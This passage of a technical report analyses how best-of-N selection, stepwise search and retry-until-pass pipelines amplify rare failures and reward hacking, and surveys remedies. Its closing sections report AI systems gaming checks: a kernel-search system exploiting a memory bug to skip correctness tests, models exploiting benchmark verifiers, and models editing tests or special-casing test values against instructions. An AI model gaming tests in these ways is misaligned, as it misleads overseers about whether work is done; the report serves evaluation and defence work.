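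Sriraman and Block offer a variant with a lower cap. The system draws N candidates and delivers one at random from the top N/M, so no answer becomes more than M times as likely, however large N is. With N = 64 and M = 8, it would choose at random among the best eight. A behaviour with a base rate of 1% could then reach at most 8%, compared with 47% under best-of-64. The scorer would rank the delivered answer above a single base answer about 93% of the time, compared with 98.5% for best-of-64. That loss seems acceptable wherever nobody has checked how the scorer treats rare failures.

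### Why a small KL divergence is weak reassurance

Researchers usually describe the effect of selection with a different number, the *Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence*. This is the average logarithm of the ratio of an answer's new probability to its old one, taken over the answers that the pipeline delivers. It is zero if selection changes nothing. With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat.

The ratio for an answer at percentile u (as a fraction between 0 and 1) is N × u^(N−1), and its logarithm is log N + (N − 1) log u. The average of log u over winning answers is −1/N. The KL divergence of best-of-N is therefore

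log N − (N − 1)/N,

or 3.17 nats for N = 64. It grows slowly. OpenAI calculated that reaching 10 nats, about as far as its reinforcement learning on tasks such as summarisation could usually go before true quality fell, would take around 60,000 candidates.

Beirami and colleagues prove that this formula, which many researchers had treated as exact, is only an upper limit. It greatly overestimates the divergence when the model has few possible answers. If a model says yes or no with equal probability and the scorer prefers yes, the true divergence cannot exceed log 2, or 0.69 nats, while the formula's value grows without limit as the number of candidates, N, increases. Beirami and colleagues found a large discrepancy with only about 20 candidates on the prompt "What is the capital of France?" The formula is nearly exact when repeated answers are very unlikely. If no single answer has a probability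 above one in a million, the error at N = 64 is at most 0.008 nats.

Beirami and colleagues suggest that such guarantees could help risk-management teams ensure that a deployed policy doesn't drift too far from a safe reference policy. This is reasonable for the model's general abilities but much less so for rare failures, because KL divergence is an average and rare answers contribute little to it.

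Suppose a pipeline raises the rate of some dangerous behaviour from one in a million to one in a thousand and otherwise leaves the distribution alone. Its KL divergence from the base policy is only about 0.006 nats, compared with 0.19 nats for best-of-2, the mildest form of best-of-n selection. Measured by divergence alone, the pipeline would appear far closer to the base policy than best-of-2, even though it makes the dangerous behaviour a thousand times as common.

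*Catastrophic Goodhart in RL with KL penalty* develops this point for models trained to maximise a reward while staying close to a base policy. If the reward occasionally contains enormous errors, a policy can obtain an arbitrarily high reward by matching the base policy almost all the time and very rarely choosing an extreme output. Its KL divergence from the base policy stays close to zero, and the change would be hard to notice from ordinary outputs. The two reward models inspected for that work showed no sign of such errors, so the extreme case may be uncommon with current scorers. The calculation for rare behaviours does not depend on the size of the errors. One remedy the post suggests is to cap how much more likely any action can become. Best-of-N already does this, since it can make an output at most N times more likely.

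An evaluator should therefore use N rather than the divergence wherever possible. With a base rate of 1%, a divergence of 3.17 nats allows a delivered rate of up to about 80%. The formula gives this same divergence for best-of-64, but knowing that the pipeline is best-of-64 lowers the maximum to 47%.

### How many clean answers a base test needs

In practice p is unknown, and the most reassuring test result is no failures. If n independent answers contain no failures, the 95% upper limit on p is the value at which this result would have a 5% chance of occurring. For n = 1,000 the limit is about 0.3%, which matches the common rule of dividing three by n.

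Selection loosens this limit considerably. If (1 − p)^n = 0.05, then (1 − p)^N = 0.05^(N/n), so the upper limit on the delivered rate is

1 − 0.05^(N/n).

The result depends only on the ratio of test answers to candidates. With 64 candidates, 1,000 clean answers from the base model provide the same guarantee against the worst scorer as about 16 clean answers from the pipeline itself (1,000 / 64 ≈ 16), which is too few to justify releasing a medical chatbot.

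| Candidates per prompt | Highest delivered rate compatible with 1,000 clean base answers | Clean base answers needed to guarantee a delivered rate below 0.1% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.3% | About 3,000 |
| 4 | 1.2% | About 12,000 |
| 16 | 4.7% | About 48,000 |
| 64 | 17.4% | About 192,000 |
| 256 | 54% | About 767,000 |

These tests are feasible for small N. A developer with 12,000 clean answers can cover best-of-4 with any scorer, and so can change the scorer later without repeating the test. About 24,000 clean answers would cover the variant that picks at random among the best eight of 64, also with any scorer.

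At N = 64 the base test has lost its main advantage. An evaluator could instead run the pipeline on 3,000 prompts and check the answers it delivers for failures. The model would still have to generate 192,000 answers, but someone would have to judge only 3,000 of them. The result would apply to one particular scorer, usually the one the evaluator wants to know about.

The limit is also of little use if the base test found failures at an appreciable rate. Claude Fable 5.1 failed on 5.33% of the harmful requests in Anthropic's test without production safeguards. If a product chose the best of 64 such answers, its failure rate on those requests could be as high as 97%. For best-of-4 the limit would be about 20%, which is more informative. A rough guide is the upper limit on the base rate multiplied by N. If this number is below the rate that the provider can tolerate, the base test is enough.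 If it is near or above 1, the base test rules out almost nothing, and the evaluator needs to look at the scorer.

### Using the scorer to narrow the range

An evaluator who can run the scorer can estimate the delivered rate instead of assuming the worst case. OpenAI describes an efficient method that uses stored base answers. The evaluator scores a large pool of answers to one prompt, then calculates how often each would be selected if the pipeline drew N of them at random. The scores determine these frequencies, so there is no need to run the selection repeatedly. The estimated delivered rate is the sum of the frequencies for the failing answers, and the same pool can be used for every N smaller than the pool.

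In a pool of 1,000 answers, the top-scoring answer is selected from every batch of 64 that includes it, which is 6.4% of all batches. An answer with 100 others above it is selected from fewer than one batch in 10,000. One failure at the top of the pool therefore adds 6.4 percentage points to the estimated rate for that prompt, while dozens of failures in the lower half add practically nothing. This makes it sensible to judge the highest-scoring stored answers first.

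Judging hundreds of answers per prompt still takes a lot of work. The method of Schweisthal and colleagues needs only one judged answer per prompt, plus a pool of unjudged answers that the scorer ranks. A separate model predicts the quality of the answers the scorer would select. The method then uses the judged answers to correct these predictions, weighting each answer by the factor by which selection changes its probability. It doesn't need the model's token probabilities, so a customer who can only buy answers through an API could use it. With enough data, its confidence limits remain valid even if the predictions are poor.

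However, the weights can be as large as N, so a few judged answers near the top of the ranking can dominate the estimate, and the uncertainty tends to grow with N. Schweisthal and colleagues recommend choosing the N with the highest lower confidence limit on its improvement over single answers, and returning to single answers if no N has a limit above zero. This protects average quality, but a failure that occurs once in 100,000 answers will probably be missing from both the judged answers and the pool, in which case the correction cannot account for it.

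### Selection at every step of a task

So far the pipeline has selected once, among finished answers, but some systems select repeatedly. A search procedure may generate several versions of the next paragraph, keep the best and continue from there. An agent (a model that takes actions through software) may propose several actions at each step and carry out the one that a scorer rates highest.

Selecting one of N options can make a continuation up to N times as likely as under the base policy. Over T steps the factors multiply, so a complete sequence can become up to N^T times as likely. With four options at each of ten steps, the limit is 4^10, or 1,048,576, although the system generates only 40 options in all. Those 40 steps of generation could instead produce four complete ten-step attempts, and picking one of those could make a sequence at most four times as likely. Beirami and colleagues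 explain that stepwise selection has the higher limit because it effectively scores an exponentially large number of complete answers.

The limit on the KL divergence grows only in proportion to the number of steps. With four options at each of ten steps, it is 6.4 nats, about the same as for a single selection among 1,600 answers. Someone who relied on that comparison would expect selection to make rare behaviours at most 1,600 times as likely, when the true limit is over a million.

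How close a system gets to the limit depends on how its failures happen. Suppose an agent does serious damage only if it skips a confirmation at each of ten steps, and the base policy skips each one with probability one in four. The base rate of damage is about one in a million, so 100,000 test runs would probably show none. If a scorer that rewards speed chooses among four options at every step, and always picks a skip when one is available, the agent skips each confirmation 68% of the time. The damage then occurs in about 2.2% of runs, more than 20,000 times the base rate.

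A failure that takes only one bad action is less alarming. If the base policy chooses such an action with probability at most 0.01% in every possible situation, then selecting from four options at each of ten steps gives a delivered rate of at most 0.4%. Requiring this bound in every situation is demanding, because earlier selections can steer the agent into situations that the base policy rarely reaches, and a test of the base policy will contain few examples of how it acts there.

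Without such a guarantee, an evaluator has to assume that selection could multiply the base rate by as much as N^T. For an agent that takes ten steps and has four options at each, showing that the delivered rate is below 0.1% would take about three billion clean runs of the base policy. No developer will run such a test, and many agents take far more than ten steps. For these systems, a clean base test places no useful limit on the delivered rate, so evidence about the product has to come from runs with its selection switched on.

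## Finding the point at which a higher score stops meaning a better answer

The limits in the previous section hold for any scorer, so they can't show whether a particular scorer makes answers better or worse. An evaluator who can run the scorer and judge answers independently of it can measure this directly. Choosing among more candidates often improves the answers up to a point, after which the score keeps rising but the answers get worse. Researchers call this *reward overoptimisation* or reward hacking.

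Khalaf and colleagues define inference-time reward hacking for any selection method with a setting that controls its strength, such as N in best-of-N. Raising the setting must increase both the average proxy reward and the KL divergence from the base policy. Reward hacking occurs if, beyond some value of the setting, the average true reward is always lower than at that value. The largest such value is the *hacking threshold*.

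### Measuring both curves

The evaluator can use the stored-pool method from the previous section, with ratings from a judge that plays no part in the selection, such as a group of people, an answer key or a much stronger model. The method gives the average score and the average rating of the delivered answer for every N smaller than the pool. As N grows, the average score can only rise, but the average rating often rises for a while and then levels off or falls. The evaluator wants to find the N at which the average rating peaks.

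Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, established this kind of measurement. Human ratings were too expensive, so a reward model with 6 billion parameters played the part of the true reward. It labelled pairs of answers, and the experimenters trained smaller proxies on those labels, from 3 million to 3 billion parameters. With d as the square root of the KL divergence, the gain in true reward under best-of-N followed the curve

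gain = d(α − βd).

Here α describes how quickly selection improves answers at first, and β describes how quickly the proxy's faults reduce that gain. The gain peaks at d = α/(2β) and falls to zero at twice that distance. Gao and colleagues chose this form using results for up to 1,000 candidates, and it then correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000.

On this curve, quality falls slowly after the peak. If the peak were at 64 candidates, best-of-1,000 would still keep 87% of the peak gain, and selection would do no net harm until about 890,000 candidates. Later examples show much steeper falls with other scorers, so an evaluator should check this shape before relying on it.

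Larger proxies and more training data gave higher peaks. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) measured the effect of data in a modern version of the experiment, with a 70-billion-parameter model as the true reward and up to 8,192 candidates for each of 128 prompts. The peak true reward grew very slowly, with the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons used to train the proxy. At that rate, repeating the gain from going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 would mean going from 300,000 to about 1.2 billion. (A plain logarithm fitted the smallest proxy's results almost as well, and would put the figure at 150 million.) More preference data therefore helps, but a provider can't expect it to make very large N safe.

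Both experiments measure how far a proxy departs from a larger reward model, so they miss any fault the two models share and any difference between the larger model's preferences and what people want. Gao and colleagues acknowledge the second as a separate source of overoptimisation.

### Why the winning answer is usually overrated

Suppose that an answer's score is its quality plus an error, and that the two are independent and normally distributed, each with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The highest-scoring of 64 candidates then has an average score of 3.31 but an average quality of only 1.66. The other half of its score is error, an overestimate known as the winner's curse.

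The winner is still much better than a single draw, whose average quality is 0. The gap between the score and the rating appears as soon as N exceeds 1, so it doesn't prove harm. In this example, quality keeps rising however large N gets. Gao and colleagues show that this holds whenever quality and error are independent and normally distributed, because the expected quality of an answer is then a fixed share of its score, and a higher score always means a better answer on average. The decline in their experiments must therefore have another cause, and they mainly blame the proxy's behaviour on unusual answers. For example, if longer answers were better throughout its training data, a proxy might keep giving longer answers higher scores well after the extra length stops helping.

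A small change to the example produces a decline. Scorer A in the table makes the normal errors just described. Scorer B measures quality perfectly for 999 answers in 1,000 and adds 10 points to the remaining one, whatever its quality.

| Candidates | Average quality with scorer A | Average quality with scorer B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 16 | 1.25 | 1.74 |
| 128 | 1.83 | 2.29 |
| 1,024 | 2.30 | 1.35 |
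| 2,048 | 2.43 | 0.92 |
| 16,384 | 2.81 | 1.76 |

B is far better than A by the usual measures. It puts two random answers in the right order 99.9% of the time, compared with 75% for A, and its errors are smaller on average. B also does better up to at least 128 candidates. With 1,024, however, most batches contain an answer that B overrates by 10 points, and B always selects that answer. With that many candidates, the scorer's accuracy on the few answers it ranks highest matters much more than its average error, and an ordinary accuracy test contains almost none of those answers.

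### Competition between right and wrong answers

When answers are either right or wrong, the same idea gives a formula for the turning point. Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada (2026), in *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems*, treat best-of-N as a contest between the highest-scoring right answer and the highest-scoring wrong one. Going from one candidate to two helps if a right answer usually outscores a wrong one. With many candidates, the outcome depends on whether the scores of right answers or wrong answers extend higher.

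If both groups' scores are normally distributed, reward hacking occurs when right answers have the higher average score but wrong answers have the larger spread. The best wrong answer catches up with the best right one at roughly

N* = exp( (μ_c − μ_w)² / 2(σ_w − σ_c)² ),

where μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the scores of correct (c) and wrong (w) answers. The formula gives only the scale of the turning point, not the exact N at which accuracy peaks.

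N* is very sensitive to the spread of the scores. Suppose right answers score one point higher on average than wrong ones, and their scores have a standard deviation of 1. N* is about 3,000 if the standard deviation for wrong answers is 1.25, but only about 7 if it is 1.5. An evaluator would need good estimates of both spreads to tell whether a scorer is safe or already harmful at N = 64.

Yano and colleagues also propose a stopping rule that needs no labels, so nobody has to judge any answers. It fits two normal distributions to the scores of a batch, assumes the one with the higher mean contains the right answers, and stops sampling before the planned budget if the fitted curves meet the condition for hacking. But the assumption fails when the scorer gives wrong answers higher scores on average, which is the case an evaluator would most want to detect. Two fitted curves are also unlikely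 to reveal a failure that occurs in 1% of answers. If the dangerous doses in the painkiller example formed a small cluster of high scores, the rule could even treat them as the right answers.

### How many times the curve can turn

Khalaf and colleagues set out to prove that the true-reward curve has at most one turning point, which would mean that it steadily rises, steadily falls, rises and then falls, or falls and then rises. According to the theorem, the shape depends on whether true reward is rising or falling at each end when the base policy's answers are ordered from lowest to highest proxy reward. If true reward rises at the low end and falls at the high end, selection first helps and then hurts.

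The claim that this result holds for any bounded true reward is too broad, and scorer B is a counterexample. As the number of candidates, N, grows, average quality rises to about 2.3 and then falls to about 0.9. It rises again because, with thousands of candidates, the pipeline can choose the best of several overrated answers. Capping quality at five standard deviations in either direction would make it bounded, as the result requires, but would barely change these figures. The proof mistakenly applies a theorem about a fixed function to one that changes with N. The conclusion does hold if true reward changes direction at most once along the line of answers.

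If the curve had only one turning point, an evaluator could extrapolate from part of it. Without knowing more about the scorer, an evaluator who sees the curve fall from N = 128 to N = 1,024 can't safely conclude that it never recovers, or that the danger is over if it later rises. The evaluator should therefore measure the curve at the N that the product uses.

### Tuning the strength of selection

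If the evaluator can find the peak, the simplest remedy is to stop there. Khalaf and colleagues offer an algorithm for this called HedgeTune. It takes a set of answers with both proxy and true rewards, replaces each proxy reward with its percentile u (as a fraction between 0 and 1), and solves for the N at which a slight increase would no longer change the average true reward. For best-of-N the condition is

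∫ r(u) × (1 + N log u) × u^(N−1) du = 0,

where r(u) is the true reward at percentile u and the integral runs from 0 to 1. The middle factor is positive only near the top of the ranking. At N = 64 it changes sign at about the 98.4th percentile, so the calculation compares the true reward of roughly the top 1.6% of answers with that of the answers just below them. If the top group is worse, N is too high.

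HedgeTune can also tune soft best-of-N, which picks a candidate at random but gives higher-scoring candidates better odds. A provider can then keep drawing 64 candidates but rely less on the highest score. The best setting is the point at which score and true reward are no longer correlated among the answers the pipeline delivers. Beyond that point, favouring higher scores more strongly no longer leads to better answers.

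Soft best-of-N has two settings, the number of candidates and how strongly it favors those with higher proxy rewards. Best-of-Poisson has one, the average of the Poisson distribution that determines how many candidates it draws beyond the first. For a given average proxy reward, its departure from the base policy, measured by KL divergence, is within 0.007 nats of the smallest possible, but this does not make the proxy more accurate.

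Khalaf and colleagues first tested the methods on a deliberately faulty proxy. They took 60,000 answers to one summarisation prompt and reversed the relation between proxy and true reward for the highest-scoring answers. When the fault affected the top 5% of answers, tuned soft best-of-N achieved about 10% more true reward than ordinary best-of-N with about 50 or more candidates. In a more realistic test, they trained small reward models on the preferences of a larger one and scored 12,600 answers to each of 800 prompts. Tuning recovered the peak true reward in the runs where reward hacking appeared. Where the proxy conflicted with the true reward throughout, the best setting ignored the scores and delivered a random candidate.

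A setting that is best on average can still be bad for safety. In the example with scorer B, average quality is highest at around 128 candidates, where the pipeline delivers one of the overrated answers on 12% of prompts, compared with 0.1% for single draws. If those answers are the ones that recommend a dangerous dose, HedgeTune would choose a setting that makes them 120 times as common, because the improvement in other answers outweighs them in the average. An evaluator should therefore plot the rate of each serious failure separately from average quality. The best setting can also differ between safety measures. In a test on robots, *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking...* (2026) reports that no single setting of soft best-of-N was best for both safe task completion and avoiding violations under every type of scorer error.

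### Limiting how far selection can go

Huang, Block and colleagues (2025) argue in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* that tuning N has a basic drawback. A provider needs a large N to find good answers but a small N to avoid the scorer's mistakes, so no single value does both well.

Their analysis compares best-of-N with a better policy that the provider wants to match. *Coverage* describes how well the base policy already produces that policy's answers. The coverage coefficient C is the better policy's probability of giving an answer divided by the base policy's probability of giving it, averaged over the better policy's answers. If the base policy is right 10% of the time, and the better policy gives the same right answers and never a wrong one, then C = 10. A high C means that good answers are rare in the base policy and take many draws to find.

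For rewards between 0 and 1, the shortfall of best-of-N compared with the better policy is at most about

C × log(1/ε²) / N + ε√N,

up to a constant factor, provided N is large enough compared with C. Here ε² is the scorer's mean squared error on single answers. The first term shrinks as N grows, because the batch is more likely to contain a good answer. The second grows because of the N-fold limit from the previous section: the mean squared error on delivered answers can be up to N times as high as on single draws, and the typical error √N times as high. A scorer with ε = 0.05 looks accurate, but the second term is already 0.4 at N = 64 and 0.8 at N = 256.

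These are worst cases. Huang and colleagues prove that some combinations of model and scorer do this badly, but they don't prove that most do. They also prove that tuning N can't always solve the problem, because even the best N can leave a shortfall of around (Cε²)^(1/3), while the best possible method would reduce it to around √(Cε²). For C = 10 and ε = 0.05, ignoring constants and logarithms, the two shortfalls are 0.29 and 0.16.

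Their alternative, InferenceTimePessimism, gives each answer y a weight

w(y) = max(0, (score(y) − λ) / β),

which is the factor by which it should become more likely than under the base policy. The provider chooses β, and the algorithm uses the candidates' scores to find the λ that makes the average weight 1. It then goes through the candidates, accepts each with a probability proportional to its weight, and delivers the first one it accepts. If it accepts none, it delivers one further draw from the base policy.

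Suppose the base policy gives five answers equally often, with scores of 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1. With β = 0.5, λ is 0 and the weights are 0, 0.5, 1, 1.5 and 2. The top answer is then twice as likely as in a single draw, even with a million candidates. Best-of-N with a large N would deliver it almost every time, or about five times as often as a single draw. In general, when scores lie between 0 and 1, no weight can exceed 1 + 1/β. At β = 0.1, a failure that occurs in 1% of the base policy's answers could therefore occur in at most about 11% of delivered answers, however badly the scorer ranked it.

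Huang and colleagues compared the two methods on GSM8K, a set of primary-school maths problems, with answers from the small model Phi-3-Mini and up to 8,192 candidates. The figures are percentage changes in accuracy relative to the base policy:

| Reward model | Best-of-8,192 | InferenceTimePessimism |
|---|---|---|
| OASST | −5.6 | +0.9 |
| Gemma-RM | +4.1 | +5.6 |
| Llama-RM | +12.1 | +12.0 |
| Armo-RM | +13.1 | +12.4 |

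With the weakest scorer, best-of-N did worse than giving a single answer, and the new method avoided that loss. It offered little benefit with the two best scorers, so it is useful mainly because it protects against a bad scorer. Many of the differences on this and other tests were within the margin of error, and the comparison used the best β for the new method, which a provider could find only with access to the right answers.

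Sriraman and Block dispute part of the theory. Because reward models learn from comparisons, they think the rate at which a delivered answer beats a base answer is a more natural measure than average numerical reward. By that measure, best-of-N with a well-chosen N is as good as any method, and InferenceTimePessimism can be much worse than their own variant, which picks at random from the top-scoring candidates. But they agree that best-of-N is still vulnerable to reward hacking when N is too large. The dispute is secondary for a safety evaluator, since both sides recommend a cap on how far selection can raise an answer's probability.

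### Penalising unfamiliar answers

*From Curiosity to Caution*, presented at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2026, argues that such caps are too conservative because they restrict all unusual answers equally, including those that are unusual because they are better. Block co-authored this paper and the two above, so the objection comes partly from someone who helped develop the approach.

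The proposed method, called caution, lowers the scores of answers that look unfamiliar to the reward model. Developers first train a small network to predict the reward model's internal activations on ordinary answers from the base policy. Its prediction error should be low on similar answers and high on unusual ones. The pipeline then subtracts a multiple of this error from each answer's score and delivers the answer with the highest adjusted score. Training the network requires prompts and sampled answers but no human labels.

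The experiments used Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, a small open model, with the OASST reward model. The table shows accuracy at the best N, then at 512 candidates. The network was trained only on GSM8K, so the other two sets test it on unfamiliar problems.

| Problems | Reward model alone | Reward model with caution | Caution penalty alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 79.3%, then 71.5% | 82.6%, then 81.1% | 81.3%, then 80.3% |
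| MATH-500 (harder maths) | 11.5%, then 8.5% | 12.3%, then 10.1% | 13.6%, then 11.9% |
| BIG-Bench Hard (mixed reasoning) | 17.3%, then 1.7% | 18.5%, then 11.0% | 22.9%, then 22.1% |

Caution clearly reduced the damage. The paper's headline gain of 15.5% seems to be the relative increase from the reward model's final accuracy on GSM8K to caution's peak. With 512 candidates for both, the gain is 9.6 percentage points. The text also describes accuracy on GSM8K as rising steadily with the number of candidates, but the results table shows a drop of 1.5 points from the peak.

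On the two harder sets, the pipeline did best when it ignored the reward model and delivered the most familiar answer. This suggests that caution can't correct for a reward model that is actively misleading, and that the provider would have needed the right answers to discover that it was. Some of the benefit of caution may also come from demoting badly formatted answers. In one example, the reward model ranked a long, wrong solution that ignored the required format first out of 1,000, and caution moved it down to 996th.

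The authors expect caution to work on safety tasks too, but they tested only reasoning. It may not, because the network learns what is familiar from the base policy's own answers. If 1% of those answers recommend a dangerous dose in the model's usual style, the network may treat them as familiar. Caution should work better against harmful answers that score highest because of odd features such as extreme length.

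### Search guided by scores for unfinished answers

Systems that select at every step need a scorer for unfinished answers. Beam search, a common version, keeps several of the highest-rated partial answers at each step. In 2024, Snell and colleagues found that on maths problems beam search did better than best-of-N on hard questions and with small budgets, but worse on easier questions and with large budgets. That pattern is consistent with overoptimisation, since a large budget gives search more chances to find steps that score higher than they should.

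Softer selection is possible here too. Khalaf and colleagues cite a 2025 method by Puri and colleagues that keeps a population of partial solutions and repeatedly resamples them, with higher-scoring ones more likely to be drawn. It resembles soft best-of-N applied at every reasoning step.

The two curves are harder to measure for search than for best-of-N, where the evaluator can use one stored pool of finished answers for every N. In search, the partial answers available at the second step depend on which ones the scorer selected at the first, so the evaluator has to rerun the search for each budget and judge the new results. The scorer's accuracy on the base policy's partial answers is also a poor guide to its accuracy during search, because after a few steps it scores only partial answers that build on ones it has already rated highly. The evaluator therefore can't apply a threshold measured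 for best-of-N to search, even if both use the same model and a similar scorer.

### What an evaluator needs to apply these remedies

All the remedies have at least one setting that somebody must choose, and most of them require access that an outside evaluator may lack.

| Remedy | Access needed to run it | What true reward is needed for |
|---|---|---|
| Best-of-N or Best-of-Poisson with a tuned number of candidates | Scores | Finding the peak |
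| Soft best-of-N | Scores | Choosing how steeply the odds rise |
| Stopping rule based on two fitted curves | Scores | Checking that the higher-scoring group is the correct one |
| InferenceTimePessimism | Scores on a bounded scale | Choosing β |
| Caution | The reward model's internal activations and typical answers from the base policy | Choosing the size of the penalty |

A provider can run all of them, but a customer who sees only the delivered answers can't run any. The provider still needs some measure of true reward. Khalaf and colleagues suggest a one-off calibration using a language model as a judge, or a reward model too expensive to run on every query. This works only if the judge doesn't share the scorer's faults. If both give higher scores to confident, well-formatted answers, both curves will keep rising with N and the evaluator will see no hacking. For the painkiller question,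 a pharmacist who checks only the recommended dose would be a better judge than a second general-purpose reward model.

Such a check can be small if selection has made a failure much more common. With scorer B at 128 candidates, 100 delivered answers would contain about 12 of the overrated answers, while a sample of 100 single answers from the base policy would contain none about 90% of the time.

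## Checking pipelines that resample until a test passes

A coding assistant that rewrites a function until its tests pass delivers the first version that passes. Unlike best-of-N, it doesn't rank candidates, so a larger budget doesn't steer it towards the answers that a scorer overrates most. But some wrong answers also pass, and a pipeline that keeps trying has many chances to produce one. An agent that repeats a task until a verifier approves the result has the same weakness.

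### How many accepted answers are correct

Let p be the probability that a single try at a task is correct. The *true positive rate* (TPR) is the share of correct answers that the test accepts, and the *false positive rate* (FPR) is the share of wrong answers that it accepts. A try is correct and passes with probability p × TPR, and is wrong but passes with probability (1 − p) × FPR. The share of accepted answers that are correct is therefore

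p × TPR / (p × TPR + (1 − p) × FPR).

Suppose a test accepts every correct answer and 5% of wrong ones. On an easy task, where half the model's tries are right, 95% of the accepted answers are correct. That share falls to 51% if 5% of the tries are right, and to 17% if only 1% are. The reliability of an accepted answer therefore depends on how hard the task is for the model, even when the test stays the same.

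Passing the test multiplies the odds that an answer is correct by TPR/FPR, which is 20 in this example. Odds of 1 to 99 become 20 to 99. For 95% of accepted answers to be correct when the model is right on 1% of its tries, the test can accept at most about 0.05% of wrong answers. A program that checks formal mathematical proofs can meet that standard, but someone still has to confirm that the proved statement is the one the user wanted.

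### What more retries add

The number of tries doesn't appear in the formula. If each try is a fresh draw from the base policy, an answer that passes on the fiftieth try is as likely to be correct as one that passes on the first. Allowing more tries only raises the probability that the pipeline delivers an answer, which is 1 − (1 − a)^K for K tries, where a is the probability that a single try passes (the denominator of the formula).

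Across a whole product, however, accuracy falls as the limit rises, because the pipeline finishes the easy tasks early and spends its later tries on the hard ones. The table assumes the same test and a model that is right on 50% of its tries for half of the product's tasks and on 1% for the other half.

| Tries allowed | Hard tasks that get an answer | Correct share of those answers | Correct share of all delivered answers |
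|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6% | 17% | 87% |
| 10 | 46% | 17% | 71% |
| 64 | 98% | 17% | 56% |

A provider that counted only tasks ending in a passing test would see their share rise from 29% to 99% and might conclude that the product had become far more reliable.

Retrying also makes faults that the test can't detect more common in the delivered answers. A given answer that passes is up to 1/a times as likely to be delivered as it is to appear in a single draw. For the hard tasks in the table, that factor is about 17. If 1% of the model's tries at such a task pass the test but contain a security hole, about 17% of the delivered answers will contain one. For the easy tasks the factor is only 1.9, so the rate of such faults in single draws is still a fair guide to the rate in the product.

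### Weaker models and imperfect tests

*The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan, 2024; ICLR 2026) measured this effect on HumanEval and MBPP, two sets of short programming problems. The original unit tests served as the verifier, and much longer test suites, which other researchers had written for the same problems, determined whether an accepted answer was correct. The experiments used at least 200 answers per problem for HumanEval and 50 for MBPP, from models of very different ability.

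Their figures for Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model from Meta, show the formula at work. On 58% of the HumanEval problems the model succeeded at least half the time, with an average success rate of 87%. On the other 42% the average was 13%. The unit tests accepted about a quarter of wrong answers. With these values, 96% of accepted answers are correct on the easier problems and 37% on the harder ones. A single try would deliver a correct answer on 56% of problems and a wrong one on 11%. Unlimited retries would raise these to 72% and 28%, adding slightly more wrong answers than correct ones. (This treats all the problems within each group as equally hard, and the tests as equally lax throughout.)

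The main conclusion is that retrying can't always bring a weaker model up to the accuracy of a stronger one. However many times a model retries, its accuracy can't exceed the share of its accepted answers that are correct, and a stronger model may exceed that share on its first try. Several of the models tested could not match a single try by GPT-4o even with infinite retries. The weaker the model, the larger the share of its accepted answers that were wrong. Part of this follows from the formula, since a lower p makes accepted answers less reliable even when the test passes every model's wrong answers at the same rate. Stroebl and colleagues speculate that weaker models also understand the problems less well and so write more fragile code.

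These models are old and the problems are short, so the percentages are a poor guide to current coding agents. But the ceiling follows from arithmetic and applies to any model that keeps drawing from the same distribution. Poor tests on some of the problems caused much of the effect, which suggests a provider would often gain more by improving poor tests than by paying for more tries.

How many tries to allow also depends on how much harm a wrong answer does. Suppose a correct answer has a value of 1, a wrong one has a value of −C, and no answer has a value of 0. Another try is worthwhile only if more than C/(1 + C) of the answers it would deliver are correct. If a hidden bug does four times as much harm as a correct answer does good, C is 4 and the threshold is 80%. With C at 4, Stroebl and colleagues found that the best limit was five tries or fewer for all four Llama models they compared.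 With C at 10, the best limit in their theoretical model was zero for almost every language model, so a provider would do better to give no answer.

In *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems*, Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues (2021) used a learned verifier to pick the best of many solutions. Accuracy improved up to 400 solutions per problem and then fell, which they attributed to solutions that fooled the verifier. This is the overoptimisation described in the previous section, and it occurred because the pipeline ranked its candidates. With a fixed pass-or-fail test and independent tries, accuracy on a given task levels off instead of falling.

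### A search that exploited its own scoring code

The calculations above assume the test's FPR is fixed. But a search for high scores can also find flaws in the scoring code and exploit them repeatedly.

In February 2025 the Japanese company Sakana AI presented a system that writes faster versions of common neural-network operations for Nvidia chips. *The AI CUDA Engineer* (Lange, Prasad and colleagues, 2025) describes how the system searches for them. Language models propose four new programs at a time. The system checks that each program's output matches a reference and times the correct ones. Before the next round, it shows the models up to five earlier programs, ordered from slowest to fastest. The company reported that some operations ran at least 50 times faster.

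Outside analysts could not confirm the performance gains Sakana AI claimed for its "AI CUDA Engineer". In a statement quoted in *Sakana AI Claims Its "AI CUDA Engineer" Can Deliver 10-100× Performance Gains* (Halfacree, 2025), the company said the system "had found a memory exploit in the evaluation code" that let it avoid the correctness check in a number of cases. The system had also found other loopholes in the benchmark's tasks. Sakana AI apologised, strengthened the scoring code and promised to revise its results.

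Lange, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Robust Agentic CUDA Kernel Benchmarking, Verification, and Optimization*, later ran a new version of the system on 200 tasks from the same benchmark. The average speedup was 3.13 times on all the tasks, but 1.49 times without the tasks that had known loopholes. The difference isn't an exact measure of the exploits, because the exclusion removes whole tasks. Still, some programs that passed the correctness check had fake speedups of 50 to 120 times. The benchmark tested each program on only one input configuration. The replacement benchmark varies the inputs and starting conditions and measures running time in several ways.

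Weak scoring code is common in benchmarks for agents. *Hardening Agent Benchmarks with Adversarial Hacker-Fixer Loops* (Zhong, Segal and colleagues, 2026) examined 1,968 tasks from five such benchmarks. Frontier models given only the task description could pass 323 of the tasks, or 16%, by exploiting the verifier. This is the share of tasks that these models could exploit, and doesn't show how often a model would do so in ordinary work. NIST, the US standards agency, considers the problem particularly acute for agents because they can often write and run code.

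### Passing the tests without solving the task

*ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) measured how often models take such shortcuts by altering the tests in two coding benchmarks so that they contradicted the written task. Models were told to follow the task as written and not to change the tests. No correct answer could pass, so every pass was a false acceptance. When one expected value was altered, GPT-5 passed 76% of the tasks drawn from real software projects but 2.9% of the short, self-contained problems. Some models edited the tests, while others wrote code that recognised the test and returned the value needed to pass.

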